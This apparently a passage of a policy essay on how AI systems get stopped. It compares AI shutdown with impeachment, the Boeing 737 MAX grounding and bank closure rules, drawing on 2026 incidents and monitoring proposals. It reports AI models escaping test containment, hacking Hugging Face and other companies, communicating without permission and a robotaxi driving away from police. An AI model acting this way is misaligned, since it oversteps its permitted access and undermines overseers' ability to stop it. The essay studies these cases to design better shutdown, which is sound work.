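The on-call staff apparently had the authority to stop the test in June, and doing so would have cost far less than withdrawing a product that people were paying for. They seem not to have understood how serious the activity was, and the team that had seen something similar in May had not told the people who needed to know. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It is unclear how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so the mistake may have been harder to avoid than it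 appears from the table.

### What the authorities did

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), so it is unclear whether it was investigating. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. On 3 August, a bipartisan group of senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge", according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

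The administration also invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to the White House on 4 August to discuss testing models before release, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *출시 전 30일간 검증"…백악관, AI기업과 '해킹 방지' 방안 비공개 논의*). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

These were all attempts to find out what had happened or to set rules for the future. OpenAI was already stopping the tests by the time any government is known to have heard that its models were responsible, so there was little left for a government to order. An authority could still have asked OpenAI to suspend its other hacking tests, but most existing powers don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, and the European Commission's powers had not yet taken effect.

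The US government therefore took its strongest action in the less serious of the two cases. Spencer Fane contrasts a jailbreak that worked on other models with an intrusion that models had improvised against a real company. The government's response depended less on severity than on whether officials found out in time and had a power that fit the case. Amazon had called officials about a product already in public use, while nobody outside OpenAI could see OpenAI's tests.

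### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause of the summer on 20 July, the day before it disclosed the break-in. It had suspended staff access to a different model, designed for long tasks, after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

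After the Hugging Face incident, the company also stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job which ones could resume.

The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August went further. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It gave two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused development for safety reasons. That earlier commitment may have made the decision easier, since managers did not have to argue from scratch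 about whether the danger was great enough.

OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen and test the isolation of its research computers and to monitor more of its models' work. It then resumed only some of its training. On 18 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. OpenAI has since released Astra.

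The company said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A few days before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a pause by one could help the other. This resembles Olson's collective action problem. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but it had already disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems.

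OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. In June, staff had let a test continue after learning that agents were communicating without permission. In September, the company halted its most important work for 11 days because a model had gained limited internet access, which suggests that it had become much more willing to stop. But the episode also shows that the improvements made in August had not fully contained its models.

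### The board that changed its mind

The oldest case concerns a person rather than an AI system, but it tested the board's authority, which ranks above all of OpenAI's internal controls. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six board members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which they could do without anyone else's approval. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

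By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal and now said he regretted it. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

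Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The following March, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of the company's products or the pace of its research.

So this was not the failed attempt to stop a dangerous system that some people assumed it was at the time. But it does show that an undisputed legal power can fail within five days if the people needed to keep the organisation running refuse to accept the result. The board made this more likely by accusing Altman of not being candid without giving the staff any examples, which left them little reason to take its side.

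### Withdrawing and restoring GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, until then the main model in ChatGPT. It wanted to replace several older models with a single new one and did not present the change as a safety measure, although there had been safety concerns about GPT-4o. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily.

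Many users objected strongly. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner and compared the change to losing a friend. The next day, Altman said paying subscribers would be able to use it again, and OpenAI soon restored it for them.

Later that year, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides. In January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

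Waiting had made the withdrawal easier, because most people had moved to newer models and the rest got two weeks' notice. It also kept a model with known problems in use for another six months. The users who protested hardest in August 2025 probably included some of those most attached to the model, who may also have been most at risk from it.

### What so few cases can show

| What was stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | What happened next |
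|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's leadership, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Five days | He returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI | Days | Restored for subscribers, then retired in 2026 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Nearly three weeks | Restored with a new filter |
| The tests behind the break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI | Not reported | Research model deactivated |
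| Some reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks | Resumed in part |
| Training and evaluation, autumn 2026 | OpenAI | 11 days | Resumed without live internet access |

Five of the six stops ended within three weeks. In two of these, in 2023 and 2025, OpenAI gave way to pressure. In the three later cases, access or training resumed after a company had changed its safeguards, so a short stop has not necessarily failed.

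These cases are too few and too similar to support a general success rate. Five of the six happened at one company, and the four from 2026 fell within about four months. The list also leaves out some cases, for example a 2023 order from Italy's data protection authority that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

The five decisions to stop an AI system all took effect. The decisions were not independent, but even if they had been, five successes would be statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. None involved a developer that openly refused a legal order, or copies of a model running on other people's computers.

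More seriously, the record leaves out incidents in which nobody thought of stopping the system. Anthropic discovered its models' three intrusions only when it reviewed their past behaviour. Meta's model reached another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up a test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Other incidents have presumably gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

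Suppose someone should have stopped an AI system in 100 incidents. If staff noticed 30 of them, seriously considered stopping the system in 10 and did so in 8, a list of known decisions would show a success rate of 80%, when the true rate was 8%.

The record probably also omits many stops that worked. Engineers routinely halt faulty training runs and tests, and a company has little reason to announce a halted run or test that caused no harm. OpenAI's decision of 27 June became public only because of what its models did afterwards. If the on-call staff had stopped the test that day, there might have been no incident to report.

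## What the removal record predicts for AI shutdown

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 recorded incidents in which an AI system did harm or nearly did, and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 (80%). In 632 of those, the legal authority or the technical means to stop it was missing, much as the Honduran Congress had no lawful way to remove the president in 2009. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't.

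These numbers are rough. Two language models classified the incidents and agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez then resolved their disagreements. The database also misses most dangers that somebody quietly averted.

The 340 unused stops are the closest equivalent to a removal power that nobody uses. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of AI shutdown with impeachment or recall, but it is possible to check whether each of the main obstacles to removal also applies to shutdown.

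### Waiting for others

An official who can order a shutdown alone doesn't need to wait for colleagues. But rival companies and countries may still wait for each other to stop first, because any that stops alone falls behind.

Suppose two AI companies each get 4 units if both keep training new models and 6 if both pause, while a company that pauses alone gets 1. Their choice depends on what a company gets if it keeps training while its rival pauses. If it gets 8, training is better whatever the rival does, which is Olson's collective action problem. If it gets only 5, both companies can settle on pausing, but each should pause only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. This is a coordination problem, and outside inspectors could solve it by confirming that both have stopped. If the figure is 8, the companies would need a penalty for training as well as inspectors.

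Some evidence suggests that the companies are at least partly waiting for each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. However, endorsing an idea is easy, so this doesn't show that any of them would pause.

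Anthropic's safety policy describes three scenarios for what competitors might do, and in two of them it commits the company to delaying development as needed. This conditional promise is a written threshold for action. If every company promises to pause once another has paused, none of them goes first, as with the ten legislators who each waited for one colleague to act.

### Dependence instead of loyalty

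AI systems have no political party to protect them, but many people lose something when one is shut down, including customers, investors, the developer's staff, government agencies that use the system and politicians who have promised growth from it. Like members of an official's party, they may resist a shutdown even if they think the system has behaved badly.

Customers don't vote on a shutdown, so they can't form a legislative shield. They can complain, lobby or sue, and employees can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Customers' dependence is also easier to reduce than party loyalty, because they can arrange a second supplier.

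In the earlier example, a dangerous model does $1 billion of damage a day and a mistaken block costs $50 million a day, so blocking the model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above 4.8%. If customers come to rely on the model so heavily that a mistaken block costs $500 million a day, that chance has to be above 33%. A backup that could do 80% of the work would lower the cost to $100 million a day and the required chance to 9%. Heavy use may also increase the damage a dangerous model does, which would strengthen the case for stopping it.

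Sometimes the shutdown itself is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of this danger where AI supports essential services. Perez describes a railway accident that shows how it can happen. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. Nobody realised that the engine was keeping the train's air brakes working. The train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people.

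### Voting thresholds, anger and disuse

No existing power to stop an AI system requires a two-thirds vote, but stopping one may require several organisations to cooperate. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* pointed out that stopping GPT-4 would have meant turning off ChatGPT and several services for programmers, possibly across dozens of separate systems. Microsoft also ran its own GPT-4 services.

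If one holdout can keep a system running, shutdown in effect requires unanimity, which is stricter than two-thirds. If five organisations each have an independent 90% chance of cutting a system off in time, the chance that all five do so is 59%. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies and internet registries fought it through a voluntary coalition, which one participant said "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

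Public anger probably matters more for creating shutdown authority than for using it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments may not be worried enough to consider a halt until there is an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act fits this pattern, since its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June without any public outcry. A witness told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the political will to restrict AI was missing, but argued for building the technical and legal means now so they are ready if that will emerges.

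Most shutdown powers are too new to have lapsed through disuse. But they can become unusable faster than constitutional powers, because software changes and the people who know how to use the controls leave.

### Where the comparison fails

One official can decide to shut down an AI model, and a shutdown is also easier to reverse than a removal. Removed presidents rarely return, but Fable 5 was back within three weeks. Officials should therefore need less evidence to suspend a model than to remove a president. However, some harms outlast a suspension. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company that pauses may likewise never make up the time it lost to rivals.

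The best argument for protecting presidents from removal is that it overrides the voters' choice, which doesn't apply to an AI system because nobody elected it. The company and its customers still have interests that deserve protection, but money can compensate them for much of what they lose.

There may also be much less time to shut down an AI than to remove an official. South Korea's Assembly impeached President Yoon 11 days after he declared martial law, which is fast for an impeachment but could be far too slow to stop an AI agent breaking into computers. Second Thoughts makes a similar point with a rocket threatened by a hurricane. By the time the storm was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

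Perez argues, though, that the law on stopping machines has always assumed that they don't resist, while a capable AI agent might work around an attempt to stop it. In this way, AI systems are more like presidents than like earlier machines. President Premadasa of Sri Lanka, for example, suspended the parliament that was trying to impeach him. Resistance by AI systems is rare so far. Perez found only two cases among the 1,213 incidents, including a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer.

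One official or agency can often order an AI shutdown, so a regulator's power to halt a product already in use is a closer comparison than impeachment.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia about four months earlier. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Britain, Australia and the European Union's regulator followed by the end of 12 March, and Canada and the United States did so on 13 March.

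The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX immediately without a vote. But on 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review had found no "systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

Some FAA engineers had already recommended grounding the aircraft because the two crashes looked similar, according to The Independent's report on a later investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA official said one engineer's preliminary analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed. Managers did not review the analysis because it lacked detailed flight data, and senior officials chose to wait for more data. CNN's Wallace says there was also evidence that the crashes were unrelated.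 According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA's steps were in line with its usual process.

If the 25% estimate was right, waiting three days carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash, and waiting a month about 13%. The real risk was lower, because other countries had already grounded many of the aircraft. Waiting a few more days for better data can seem reasonable each time someone suggests it, even though the risk adds up.

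The countries that relied most on the aircraft were not always the slowest to ground it. Chinese airlines flew about a quarter of the fleet, yet China grounded it first. China also had a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, so caution may not have been its only motive. The United States, by contrast, was home to the manufacturer, and its own regulator, the FAA, had certified the aircraft as safe. On 12 March, Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump to say that the aircraft was safe, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 Max timeline*. There is no clear evidence that the call delayed the grounding.

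Regulators may also have been waiting for each other. Fortune (2019) reported that Britain and Australia had broken with a long-standing convention of following the FAA, and that later groundings made China's early decision look more legitimate. Canada's transport minister, who had said he would not hesitate to fly on a 737 MAX, cited new data when he changed his mind on 13 March (Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*). The FAA cited "new evidence" from the crash the same day (Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, 2019). By then Canada and the US were nearly alone in still letting the plane fly, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence influenced them and how much their isolation did.

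The FAA's order had no end date. It lasted until November 2020, when the FAA specified the changes each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

### Closing banks under fixed triggers

American bank regulators once had similar freedom to wait. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that regulators preferred to work informally with banks that were short of capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). In about half of 72 sampled cases, this approach had neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the shortage.

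Later that year, Congress passed rules called prompt corrective action. Under the statute, 12 U.S.C. § 1831o, regulators "shall" act, which makes acting a duty. A bank whose capital falls below a set level has to submit a plan to restore it. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to close it. They can use another remedy only if the bank's main regulator and the deposit insurer, the FDIC, both agree and document their reasons.

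The financial crisis tested these rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell below the required capital levels between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still short of capital or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

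All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were similar to those from 25 banks that failed without first going through the process. GAO concluded that the rules had not prevented widespread losses. But looking only at failures biases the assessment against the rules, because it leaves out banks that recovered or closed cheaply, some of them perhaps because regulators acted early.

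Much of the delay came before a bank reached the trigger, because capital usually falls only after loans have gone bad or managers have made serious mistakes. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. Regulators still had discretion to act during that time, but they often did nothing or waited until the final days, much as they had before 1991.

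In a more recent case, regulators acted quickly but too late. The FDIC learned of unexplained transactions at a small bank on 23 December 2024, and regulators seized the bank 25 days later, according to Orrick (2026). But at least $20.7 million of deposits had been missing from the bank's main records, and the insurance fund's loss equaled about 62% of the bank's total assets.

Capital triggers also gave no useful warning before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, because its reported capital still looked healthy. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found weaknesses in how regulators escalated their concerns.

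Fixed triggers probably sped up the last stage of bank closures but did little to shorten the delay before it, though this is hard to compare cleanly with the years before 1991 because economic conditions were so different. A trigger for AI shutdown could also do little about the earlier delay, particularly since a model's danger is harder to measure than a bank's capital.

### Five predictions

| If | Then | What would count against it |
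|---|---|---|
| One official can order a stop alone | Officials use the power sooner than one that needs a vote, but less evenly | Single officials wait as long as legislatures do, or treat similar incidents alike across several administrations |
| A narrower limit is technically possible | Governments and companies choose it over a full shutdown | They repeatedly shut systems down completely when a narrower limit was available |
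| Many people rely on a system | It is stopped later than an equally dangerous system that few people use | Widely used systems stop just as quickly |
| A leading company pauses without its rivals | The pause is short | A leading company halts its main training for three months while its rivals continue |
| A rule sets a trigger in advance | People act faster after the trigger, but not before it | Action after the trigger is no faster, or people also respond faster to early warnings |

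Anyone making these predictions now already knows what happened in 2026, so the cases that fit are only weak support, and those that don't fit are more informative.

The prediction about single officials fits the US government's conduct, since it acted within about a day of Amazon's warning in June but ordered nothing in July. However, most existing powers didn't cover the July incident, so gaps in the law may explain the difference. The FAA's slowness in 2019 also shows that a single decision-maker isn't always quick.

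Most of the evidence supports partial limits. The June order became a full shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively, and Commerce lifted it in stages. OpenAI also let some work continue during its pauses. Perez cites a US regulator's recall of about two million Teslas over a driver-assistance feature. The recall was a software update, and every car stayed on the road. California, by contrast, suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits altogether after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

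The prediction about dependence fits the cases worst. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people and went offline three days after its release, while OpenAI let a research test with no customers continue in June. GPT-4o fits better, because OpenAI restored it when many users objected and retired it when few were left. Perhaps how long people have relied on a system matters more than how many do, since people can't rebuild their work around a model in three days. That would need testing on new cases. Perez's data can't test it, because they record how autonomously each system acted, not how many people relied on it.

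OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days fit the prediction that a lone pause will be short, but they may have ended because the company had fixed enough of the problems. Companies can also pause without telling anyone. Perez notes that Anthropic revealed only in August 2026 that it had rolled back some of a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April. A long secret pause would be evidence against the prediction, but outsiders might never learn of it.

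Some evidence supports the prediction about triggers. OpenAI's August pause followed a trigger in its existing policy. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) also reports the company's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. If so, better detection would have helped more than a faster switch. But the company made this estimate after learning what the agents had done, and future incidents may look different.

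### Making shutdown easier without making it easier to abuse

An automatic trigger, like the one for Britain's recall petitions, removes the need for someone to go first. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", while Anthropic is focusing more on whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage at all. Monitors need to be very accurate because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 research jobs are dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 0.1% of the safe ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms, and only about 8% of its alarms will be real.

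That may be acceptable if a false alarm only interrupts a research job for half an hour, but it would be much worse if each one cut off a hospital. A sensible compromise would be to have alarms stop research jobs automatically, but trigger only a narrow limit and an urgent review for widely used products.

Perez discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation, which would make shutdown the default. This would help if officials are slow to act, but it would also let a hostile government shut a company down by doing nothing. The rules would therefore need to specify what a company has to show to get a renewal, and let it appeal quickly if the regulator refuses or doesn't answer.

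Rehearsals are less risky. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. News of the death may have helped as much as the campaign did. An AI shutdown rehearsal should include every company needed to stop the system and check whether anything essential breaks when the system shuts down.

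Customers who depend on an AI system would resist its shutdown less if others shared the cost. Closing a bank is easier because deposit insurance, funded mostly by banks, protects most customers. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund that provides backup services during a shutdown and compensates customers if the order was mistaken. But customers might then take less care to avoid relying on a single system, and officials might order shutdowns too readily if somebody else pays.

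*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. The group would rather require rigorous testing, secure design and resilience, according to an excerpt posted by the University of Florida (2026). Attackers do target safety controls. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. This is a good reason to secure the switch and verify who is using it. But testing and secure design sometimes fail, and somebody then has to be able to stop the system.

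Officials can also use a shutdown power as a political weapon. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, set conditions for restarting the system and expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are needed. A 14-day limit on the June order against Anthropic would have made Commerce justify it again on 26 June.

Another option is to let one official suspend a system immediately but require a second body to approve any extension. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment works roughly like this when a president disputes a declaration of incapacity, since the vice president stays in charge only if Congress agrees. For AI, the second body could be a court or an independent panel, and a simple majority would probably be enough because an AI system has no electoral mandate to protect.

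Officials must not be able to restart an order's time limit by issuing the same order again. When a court blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium, the Interior Department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction had covered only the first order.
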